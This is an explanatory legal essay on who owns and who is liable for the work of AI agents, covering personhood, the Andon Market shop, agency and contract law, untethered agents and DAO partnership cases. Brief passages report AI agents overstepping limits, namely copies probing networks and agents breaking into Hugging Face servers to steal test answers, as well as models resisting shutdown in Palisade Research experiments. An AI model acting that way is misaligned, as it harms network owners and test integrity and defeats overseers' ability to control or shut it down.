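# Who owns and who answers for what AI agents create together: legal personhood, liability and AI-run organizations

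## Legal persons, AI agents and the questions to ask in order

An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions with little human supervision. It may write and release a program, order stock, pay a supplier or interview a job applicant, possibly alongside AI agents that work for other people. What they make together can be worth money and can cause harm, so someone has to own it and someone has to answer for it. Under present law an AI agent can do neither, because only legal persons can own property or owe debts, and no legal system counts an AI agent as one. A court has to look for the humans and organizations behind the software, which is much harder when the AI agents on a project work for several different people.

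### Persons, companies and debts

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the two kinds that the vast majority of legal systems recognize. Natural persons are human beings, who have the status simply because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities to which the law gives certain rights and duties. Corporations are the most common example, but religious bodies and governments can also qualify.

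Lawmakers have extended juridical personhood widely. Chesterman's examples include temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that in cases like the river, the legal person is an organization rather than the river itself. The organization is tied to a group of humans and has rights and duties concerning the river, and a legislature can create or abolish it with a vote.

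A juridical person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Take a bakery company with two shareholders. The company, not the shareholders, owns the ovens and owes the rent. If one shareholder falls behind on a car loan, her bank cannot seize the ovens; at most it can go after her shares. Lawyers and economists use the term "asset partitioning" for this separation between the entity's property and its owners' property, which gives each set of creditors its own pool. Limited liability protects the owners. If the bakery fails while it still owes rent, the shareholders lose what they put in but owe the landlord nothing more. Chesterman notes that courts can remove this protection, or "pierce" the corporate veil, when people use it to perpetrate fraud or injustice.

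People who trade together without registering anything usually lack that protection. They may owe the business's debts personally, often under joint and several liability, so a creditor can make any one of them pay the whole amount. Suppose three people owe $90,000 on those terms, and only one has savings. The creditor may collect all of it from that person, who can then claim $30,000 from each of the other two but bears the loss if they have no money or have disappeared.

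Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did, and they mean something different by it. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. For example, an estate manager who signs a lease for a landowner is an agent. Her signature binds the landowner, who can sue her if she exceeds her authority. The computing sense requires much less. Alexander and colleagues adopt a definition of agentic AI as systems that can "autonomously plan and act to achieve goals with little or no human oversight". A program can meet that definition without being able to consent or pay damages.

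An AI agent can still have a principal, in the sense of a person or entity on whose behalf it acts. The principal is often the deployer, the person or firm that puts the AI agent to work. The developer, which trained the underlying model, is usually a separate company.

### Where the rights and duties go instead

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander and colleagues find that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has settled the question. In 2017, Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, an apparent exception that Chesterman classes as a publicity stunt.

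Alexander and colleagues explain that the law generally traces the effects of an object back to a subject, such as the manufacturer of a defective product or the owner of a dog that bites. A lawsuit can name a thing as the defendant, as in the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but this does not make the thing responsible. It lets a court decide who gets the property when the owner is absent or unknown. If no subject can be found, lawyers speak of an "act of god", and whoever suffered the loss bears it.

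A legislature could change the status of AI. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could confer personality on AI systems, that none has to, and that for now all of them should refrain. In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood broadly, as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of a person other than an individual, and forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize that status in artificial intelligence. A Utah court therefore could not give an AI agent the legal status of a human being or a corporation.

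### Andon Market: one firm behind the software

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under the management of an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, gave Luna internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000, and instructed it to start a shop and run it profitably (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It advertised for staff on job sites and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews; some of them had an offer after about three minutes (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes a local artist who negotiated directly with Luna over which of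 her pieces the shop would display and on what terms.

The Andon Market website goes further, advertising "San Francisco’s first AI-owned boutique" and carrying a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, describes the AI agent as making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turning to "the Board" when it meets a constraint such as a broken tool.

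Luna legally owns nothing in the shop. Stan says Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, while Leib says the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed it. Both can be right, since a company can sign only through people. If the two signed in the firm's name, the firm owes the rent and they are not personally liable for it. The rent is around $7,500 a month, or about $270,000 over the full term. That is well over twice Luna's budget, so a landlord with a claim on that budget alone could not have recovered the full rent. By late April the shop had spent about $15,000 on inventory and sold about $2,000 worth of goods, and by mid-August it had still not made a profit.

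Employment follows the same pattern. Andon Labs formally employs every worker, on guaranteed pay. In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, and headlines attributed the decision to Luna. Stan describes more human involvement. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the firm reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If the worker wanted to contest the dismissal, the party to sue would clearly be Andon Labs, as the legal employer.

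Luna's software has since changed. In August it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a December photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a tablet on the counter displaying the name Claude Fable 5.2. If Luna had been the tenant and the employer, someone would have had to decide whether the new model inherited the old one's obligations. Andon Labs was both, so the change of model made no difference to the landlord or the staff.

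It is unclear whether Andon Labs is part of Anthropic. Axios describes it as an arm of Anthropic, but Stan calls it a startup and Leib says its two founders run it. An unpaid supplier would want to know, although even a parent company does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts.

Andon Market may be the work of several AI agents rather than one. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that each Andon Labs business runs on a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Having several agents causes no legal difficulty here because they all work for Andon Labs, but difficulties arise when there is more than one principal.

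### The worked case: three AI agents, three principals

In this invented case, Ana's firm, a freelancer named Ben and a third party each deploy one AI agent. The third party is known only as the holder of a digital wallet, the software that controls an account on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync). Two of the three agents run on the same developer's model.

The AI agents agree in a chat channel to build a booking tool, and nobody registers a company. Each principal's wallet supplies $20,000, so the common treasury starts at $60,000. The agents build and sell the tool, and sales bring the treasury to $300,000. Then a flaw they wrote into the tool costs customers $2 million.

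"Agree" is shorthand here for the three programs exchanging messages and then acting on them. A court would have to decide, among other things, whether those messages bind anyone.

The treasury covers 15 percent of the loss, which leaves $1.7 million unpaid. If a company with limited liability had owned the project, the customers would normally bear that shortfall and each principal would lose only their stake in the venture. If the principals are jointly and severally liable, Ben, who put in $20,000, could owe the entire $1.7 million.

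When one AI agent has one owner, as at Andon Market, a claimant starts from a single instruction and a single budget. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store. The booking tool has no single instruction or budget behind it, and the plan for it may have taken shape only in the exchange among the three AI agents, without any principal asking for it. In that case, Ana and Ben could each truthfully tell a court that they gave no such order.

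Finding the cause of the harm is also harder. When a single autonomous system goes wrong, Chesterman writes, the fault may lie in the programmer's code, the operator's oversight, the manufacturer's design or the system's own learning. Here there are three operators to examine, and there may be no faulty part, because one AI agent's code may work properly alone and fail only when it interacts with another's. Two AI agents built on the shared model may also have the same blind spots, so that one checks the other's work and misses the same mistake. That gives the customers a reason to examine the role of the model's developer too, although it never joined the project or received any of the money.

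The principals also have claims against one another. Ana's firm may argue that Ben's AI agent wrote the faulty part, and Ben may claim a third of the treasury whatever happens. The law may treat all of them as business partners even though they have never met, in which case each could owe money for what the others' AI agents did. Nobody can find the wallet holder, so any share of the loss assigned to that holder will in practice fall on Ana's firm, Ben or the customers.

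### The order of questions

The case becomes manageable when a lawyer takes the questions in the following order, since the later answers lean on the earlier ones.

1. Whose acts were these? The customers have to connect the flawed code to Ana's firm, Ben, the wallet holder or the developer before any of them can owe anything.

2. What organization, if any, have the principals already formed? The project may be a general partnership, the default form of two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one. It may be an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that has not registered as an entity but that others can often sue under its own name. American courts have already put such labels on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups whose rules and treasury run on blockchain software, usually under the votes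 of token holders.

3. Who owns the tool and the $300,000? If an organization exists, it may own both in its own name. If none does, the principals have to establish their separate shares, and the rules for money differ from the rules for code.

4. Who pays the $2 million? Legal responsibility is only half of this, because a defendant may be judgment-proof, which means having too few assets to pay the damages a court may award. Ben, a freelancer, may well be in that position.

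5. Which legal form should a project like this take? Ana's lawyer would want to raise this before the first sale. One option is a legal wrapper, a registered entity that people form to hold the assets and liabilities of a group that had none.

6. Does the law need new forms for AI? Only a legislature can supply them. Delaware is considering a company type with an AI agent as its legally recognized manager, though the bill was still an unintroduced draft in November 2026, as Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports. Making the AI agent itself a legal person would be a much larger step.

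## Tracing an act to the people behind the AI agents

The customers who lost $2 million on the booking tool have to establish which AI agent wrote the flaw and whom that agent was working for before they can make anyone pay. They may be able to establish only one of these facts. A log may show which program wrote the faulty line but not who deployed it. Or Ana's firm and Ben may both admit to deploying an AI agent, while nobody can tell whose agent wrote the line.

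### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates the AI agents from one another by sorting programs into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

They illustrate the first with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. It launches seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service running on another company's model, while a cluster of small open-source AI agents probes the neighbors' routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because his network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The records show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. No one claims it, and the small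 AI agents no longer exist. Thin identity has failed, and an investigator must find the human behind the act before asking whether that person was careless.

They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna therefore does nothing to deter Betty. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs, or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them, and only a penalty on both will work. The booking tool could raise the same difficulty. Barring the AI agent that wrote the flaw would achieve very little for a payment company if the other agent on the same model pursues the same ends and takes over its work.

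Each person has one body, so courts rarely have to decide what counts as the same person. But the operator of an AI agent can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and the copies may then diverge. One AI agent can launch dozens of others, on several companies' models, and delete them within minutes. An agent can also keep its name while its parts change, as Luna did when it moved to a new model. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. For those models, at least, the presence of other copies affected behavior, so a sanction aimed at a single copy may be ineffective.

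A court today mainly needs thin identity, because only legal persons can owe anything and thin identity leads to a defendant. Thick identity matters mainly as evidence, since a court that confuses Ben's AI agent with Ana's will blame the wrong principal. Arbel and colleagues expect human accountability to fall short, because some principals will be abroad, dead or judgment-proof, and even a careful one cannot review every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They would therefore aim some legal consequences at AI agents directly, which makes no sense until the law can tell the agents apart.

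Desai and Riedl (2026) are less worried. They find that ordinary client-server design, in which a program gets a service only by sending requests to a machine that someone else runs, already addresses several of the concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. Their argument is persuasive where the AI agent has to go through a server whose operator keeps records and can refuse requests. It is less persuasive for open-source models on private machines.

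A long chain of AI agents can hide who was at fault as well as who was involved, so fault may still be unclear after the human is found. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the bots, and the user asked for something lawful. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a causal graph of everyone and everything involved. For each AI system, courts would examine the goals it pursued, the consequences it could predict and the safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence about the choices of developers, deployers and users. The method could help a judge divide blame between Ben and the developer of his model, but it cannot identify someone whose name is unknown.

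### Agreements that no human read

American law has had a rule for contracts between machines since before modern AI agents existed. It is in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model state statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have enacted UETA, while New York has its own law on electronic signatures. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. An AI agent in a chat channel easily fits that definition.

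Section 14 is the central provision. In the version the Maine Legislature enacted, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies this to a shopper's AI agent dealing with a store's agent, and concludes that such systems can probably bind the people who use them.

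Ana and Ben therefore cannot avoid being bound merely by showing that they never read the messages. But section 14 does not establish that a contract exists. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and UETA's drafters left it to other law to decide whether a given record belongs to a given person. The Act also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement.

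The drafters had simpler machines in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits and a supplier's computer that confirms the order. They described an electronic agent as a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

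Agency law leads to a similar result. Its main American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The *Restatement*'s definition of agency, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, requires two persons who both consent, so a program does not qualify. A comment on section 1.04 accordingly treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as principals or agents, even when the programs malfunction in ways no one anticipated.

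If a court treats an AI agent as a tool, Ben answers for whatever deal it makes. If the court borrows from agency law instead, it will ask whether the deal fell within the authority that Ben gave, or appeared to give. The choice has been open since UETA was drafted. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, a newsletter from a company that sells web-browsing AI agents, describes a memorandum to the drafters in favor of treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, but with defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, a legal commentary, frames the practical question as when a principal's earlier delegation and the AI agent's later conduct together amount to assent.

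The Future of Privacy Forum points out that UETA lets a person avoid some automated transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. This right, in Section 10, covers only errors that an individual made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the individual loses it once they have benefited from what the other side provided. Ben would struggle to use it against a mistake by his own AI agent, and Ana's firm can't use it because the firm is not an individual.

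### Whose knowledge, and whose act

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew. In many legal systems, a person who knows that the other side has made a serious mistake about the terms cannot hold them to the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply such a rule to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off normal price data, and a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 used a price its programmer had set for such an event. The program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

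The programs on both sides only followed their code, so the majority considered the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. It found that he had not known of or exploited any mistake, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's rule works for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, because someone chose the fallback price. But no human chose the words that the three AI agents exchanged about the booking tool. The developer trained a general model and had never heard of the project, and Ben may have written one sentence of instructions. A court that followed *Quoine* literally might find that no human had any relevant knowledge. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply here,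 since a judge can ask what Ben would have realized if he had read the chat.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada in effect argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument because the bot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted by TinyFish, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. The decision shows that a tribunal may quickly dismiss the idea that the software is to blame, but it binds no other court, and it involved one company with one chatbot on its own site.

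The closest recent appellate ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was therefore accessing Amazon's computers, in breach of a federal anti-hacking law. The court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, holding that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

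By the same reasoning, messages from Ben's AI agent look like Ben's acts rather than those of the company that developed the model. The analogy is imperfect because Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, whereas Ben may never have asked for a booking tool. The judges expressly left open tort claims and the possibility that more control by Perplexity would change the answer. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman writes of an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software provider becomes the relevant actor. He also asks what the ruling means for the users, against whom Amazon may still have claims.

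The case was about computer access, so it did not decide when an AI agent's agreement binds anyone. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for AI agents. A lawyer advising Ana in late 2026 therefore has to argue mostly from a 1999 statute and from decisions about simpler software.

### AI agents with no traceable principal

All of these rules assume that there is someone to find. The essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* calls an AI agent "untethered" if no one can trace its actions, in any meaningful or actionable way, to a legally accountable person or institution. The essay contrasts such agents with the OpenAI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had made and deployed those agents, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue.

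An AI agent can end up with no one who can be held responsible for it, even if it never escaped anyone's control. Some people release agents on purpose. A deployer may die, disappear, or live in a country such as North Korea, where a foreign court's orders have no effect. A shell company may own the agent on paper but have no money to pay a claim. One agent may also launch another, which launches a third, until no one can connect the last to the first. Tracing the model instead may not help, since a stranger may have retrained it or merged it with someone else's.

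The wallet holder in the worked case could be a person who prefers to stay hidden, a shell company, or an AI agent that has been spending from the wallet since its deployer lost interest.

### IDs, logs and registration

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure whose aims include visibility and liability. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, likewise treats registration and identification of autonomous AI agents as groundwork the law needs before it can produce and apply rules.

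The most modest version is a signed log. Arbel and colleagues describe a system in which the holder of a master key, a secret code for digital signatures, issues limited permissions to other AI agents. For example, one may inspect network settings and another may spend up to $100. A bank checks the signature and the limit without deciding whether two programs are "the same" AI agent. Every signed action leaves a record that an investigator can follow back to the master key. The design is part of their proposal for an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, but similar keys already secure email and bank transfers. If the booking tool's code had carried such signatures, the customers would know whose key approved the faulty line, though they would still have to rule out that the key was stolen.

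A log is of little use if nobody knows who holds the master key, which is the gap that registration is meant to fill. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the AI agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration makes it a defined object of legal governance and offers legal protections as a reason to join.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that pays claimants if the registrant does not, and a contract for resolving disputes.

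Werbach expects insurers to use the resulting information to price the risk, so that the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. That may well work for businesses that want customers to trust their AI agents, but a wallet holder trying to avoid creditors has no such reason to sign up.

Compulsory registration would have to work through the businesses that AI agents need. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* suggests starting with computing power, since no AI agent can run without it, and possibly making anyone who deals with an unregistered AI agent liable for its conduct. It cites Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, who would treat an unregistered AI agent like a ship without a flag, as presumptively unlawful and something every compliant provider could refuse to serve. In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel objects that such a rule regulates the computing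 firms, payment companies and others that might deal with an untethered AI agent, not the agent itself.

Those firms would carry much of the cost. Computing providers would have to change how they grant access, and banking regulators would have to accept the new credentials as proof of identity. If registration also required capital, the requirement would work like a tax, and setting it too high could drive activity to places without the rule. An AI agent with no human behind it would need to have earned that capital before registering, so it would already have been operating outside the system.

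Making identities hard to fake adds a further expense. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft circulated through the body that develops internet standards, ties each top-tier identity to a security component in a separate physical device. Identities backed only by software get a lower level of trust. The seventeen copies in the home-internet story would therefore need seventeen devices to hold separate top-tier identities. If they shared one identity, the register would provide thin identity, since the copies could be traced to their owner, but not thick identity, since they could not be told apart.

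No register would catch every AI agent. The untethered-agents essay lists providers that ignore the rules, privately owned hardware and stolen credentials as ways around it, and concedes that the system would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. An AI agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* warns that AI agents can invent identities in bulk and pass verification checks with generated documents. Registration could still make anonymity harder, and so rarer. But AI Frontiers describes the protocols and standards as early-stage, so parties to a dispute today have to work with whatever records exist.

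### The chat-channel agreement and the missing wallet holder

For Ana's firm and Ben, much depends on what they told their AI agents to do. Suppose Ben wrote, "Find paying projects and put up to $20,000 into them." The agreement then falls within his instructions, section 14 defeats the objection that he never read it, and he has very probably made a contract. If he asked only for help with email, and the AI agent found the key to his wallet by itself, the case is much less clear. Under the tool theory he may still answer for the result, but a court that asks whether the AI agent had authority could well decide that he isn't bound.

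Ben's later conduct may matter more than his instructions. If he noticed the project and took some of the revenue, or knowingly left his money in while sales brought the treasury to $300,000, he would find it hard to deny the agreement. In agency law this is ratification, meaning approval after the fact. Since his AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, a judge might instead treat Ben's own behavior as acceptance of the agreement.

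If a person or company is behind the wallet, that holder can be a party to the contract on the same terms as Ben, and the others' only problem is that they don't know whom to name in a claim. If nobody is behind it, there is probably no third party, because UETA defines a transaction as occurring between two or more persons. Any contract would then be between Ana's firm and Ben, though they may have thought they had a third partner to share the losses.

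Ana's lawyer should preserve the chat, the code history and the key records before anyone deletes them. The blockchain may show that the wallet's $20,000 came from an exchange that had to check its customers' identities. Companies that sold the third AI agent its computing power or model access may hold billing details, which a court could order them to disclose. Until the person behind the wallet is identified, Ana's firm and Ben would be unwise to release any of the treasury to whoever signs with the wallet's key, since a signature shows only that the signer controls the key, not that they are entitled to the money.

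All of these leads may fail. It would have been far easier to tell the AI agents, before the first deposit, to pool money only with principals who had passed an identity check, although someone with a well-forged passport might have passed it.

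## Deciding whether the project is already a partnership or association

Even if the customers trace all three AI agents to Ana's firm, Ben and the wallet holder, they may never learn whose agent wrote the flaw. If those three principals were partners, the customers would only have to prove that someone in the venture was at fault. Under partnership law, a partnership owes compensation for wrongs that its partners commit in the ordinary course of its business, and each partner is liable for what the partnership owes.

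People can become partners without meaning to, so Ana's lawyer has to ask whether the booking project became an organization while the AI agents were building it. No court has decided this question for AI agents, but several have decided a similar one for DAOs.

### The elements of a partnership

Most American states have enacted a version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act (RUPA), a model statute. Under section 202, two or more persons who associate to carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". California has the same test, and two federal trial courts there have applied it to DAOs, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (Southern District, 2023) and *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Northern District, 2024).

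A partnership requires two or more legal persons. Companies count, so Ana's firm can be a partner. Andon Labs and Luna could not form a partnership, because only Andon Labs is a legal person.

A business for profit has to aim at making money, whether or not it succeeds. This is rarely disputed, and the booking tool clearly qualifies because the AI agents built it to sell.

Most of the argument is about co-ownership. Judges look for a right to take part in running the business, a share in its profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or work. Control matters most. The Southern District of California quoted an older state decision that called some participation in management "virtually essential". In California, profit sharing is strong evidence of a partnership but not a requirement, because the legislature removed it from the definition. Under RUPA, anyone who receives a share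 of the profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the share is a payment such as wages, rent or the repayment of a debt. Chhabria notes that profit sharing is essential to a joint venture, which is closely related to a partnership.

In deciding whether people are partners, the law considers whether they meant to do business together, not whether they wanted the legal label. Two friends who buy a food truck, run it together and split the takings may be partners even if neither has heard of partnership law, because they meant to run the business together. This kind of intent matters a great deal for a principal whose AI agent joined a venture without telling him.

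Once a partnership exists, all partners are jointly and severally liable for its obligations unless the claimant agrees or the law provides otherwise. A creditor may sue the partnership and any or all of the partners in one action. Under RUPA, however, a judgment against the partnership alone cannot be collected from a partner's own property, and a creditor who also has a judgment against the partner must normally use up the partnership's assets first. Someone who joins an existing partnership is not personally liable for obligations it had already incurred, although they can lose the money they put in.

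### The elements of an unincorporated association

The definition of an unincorporated association is looser. California's statute requires a group of two or more persons "joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose", whether or not they seek profit. California courts ask whether the members share a common purpose and function under a common name, and whether fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity. The federal definition is similar but does not require the purpose to be lawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both definitions in its *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), a ruling in the Ooki DAO case.

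These definitions mainly determine whether a claimant can sue the group under its own name, not whether its members have to pay. California's procedural code uses the phrase "a partnership or other unincorporated association", so a group can be both a partnership and an unincorporated association. If it is, its members owe its debts because they are partners.

Members of a nonprofit group are much better protected from the group's debts than partners are. The Revised Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, another model statute, covers members who join under an agreement for common nonprofit purposes. The agreement may be oral, or a court may infer it from conduct. The act treats the association as an entity separate from its members, who do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it. California has a similar rule for its nonprofit associations. A member who personally injures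 someone is still liable for the injury. Wyoming's decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, builds on the same separation between an association and its members.

Ana's firm and Ben would have trouble claiming this protection. A nonprofit association can sell things, but it has to spend the proceeds on its nonprofit purpose, with exceptions such as reasonable payments for work. The AI agents' exchange gave the booking tool no purpose except making money for the principals.

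### bZx: a claim against every token holder

The bZx Protocol was blockchain software for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed funds. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, first controlled it through a company, bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 they handed control to a DAO. Anyone who held its tradeable BZRX tokens could propose actions for the DAO and vote on them. Kistner said on a public call that the founders could do little if regulators demanded compliance, "because we've given it all to the community".

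In November 2021 a hacker emailed a malicious Word document to one of the protocol's developers. The document exposed the private key to the funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol used, and the hacker took about $55 million. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that, according to the complaint, would take thousands of years to repay users in full. Nineteen users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued the DAO, its founders and several companies for negligence.

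The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support the claim. In March 2023 the Southern District of California held that the alleged facts would support a finding of partnership. The defendants did not seem to dispute that the DAO was an association of two or more persons running a business for profit, so the dispute was over whether the token holders were co-owners. The defendants said the holders' powers covered only a narrow set of technical settings. The court replied that partners can each control a limited part of a business. The holders could vote to hire people, change the organization's goals or pay treasury assets to themselves. The court was willing to infer from this power to share profits that they had also agreed to share losses.

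Under this approach, anyone who held a BZRX token was a partner. The defendants called that a "radical expansion" of partnership law. The court disagreed, pointing out that those in charge had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability.

The outcome for each defendant depended mostly on whether the complaint supported an inference that they held tokens. Kistner and two investment companies, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, stayed in the case, although both companies denied ever holding any. The court dismissed the claims against bZeroX LLC and Leveragebox LLC, another company the founders controlled, because nothing in the complaint suggested that either held tokens or helped manage the DAO. It also dismissed the claim against Bean because he had too little contact with California for its courts to have jurisdiction over him, even though it found that the users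 had adequately alleged he was a partner. The court allowed the users to amend their claims against all three.

### Ooki: a lawsuit delivered by chat box

Ooki DAO succeeded the bZx DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for futures and similar trading, settled with Bean and Kistner for $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. The CFTC also sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform.

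A lawsuit cannot proceed until the defendant has formally received it, but Ooki DAO had no address, officers or registered agent. The CFTC put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and announced them on its discussion forum. The judge, Orrick (2022), approved this in October. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, then objected that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet.

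In December the Northern District of California rejected the objections. Judge Orrick reasoned that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group because they controlled the keys to the software and the treasury. He found that they had joined by mutual consent, since anyone who did not want the voting power could have sold the tokens or given them away. Their common purpose was governing the DAO, and even those who abstained or voted against a measure took part in that. The objectors cited California decisions that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because they lack a lawful purpose. Orrick distinguished those decisions because running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the rules. He also thought fairness supported treating the DAO as an association, because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

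When the ordinary methods of service fail, California allows a court to approve any method reasonably likely to give actual notice. Orrick accepted service through the chat box partly because, soon after the CFTC delivered its papers, a post on the forum acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next. He also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, whom it had identified as token holders.

Nobody defended the DAO in court. A lawyer at the investment company Grayscale, quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, said that anyone who did so could be established as a member and exposed to liability. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, which a claimant can obtain when the defendant does not respond. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) set a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three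 violations. It also banned further violations and required the removal of the DAO's website. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023) notes that the order extended to companies providing the DAO's web hosting or domain names. A regulator can enforce an order through such companies even when it cannot find the members.

The Northern District of California's *Judgment* imposes the penalty on "defendant Ooki DAO" alone and sets no amount for any individual token holder to pay.

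### Lido: which investors took part

Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency and uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, in return for rewards. According to the complaint, it had more than $30 billion in use at a time and more than 70 employees. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. One of the three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels also sued four investors that were easier to reach: Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures.

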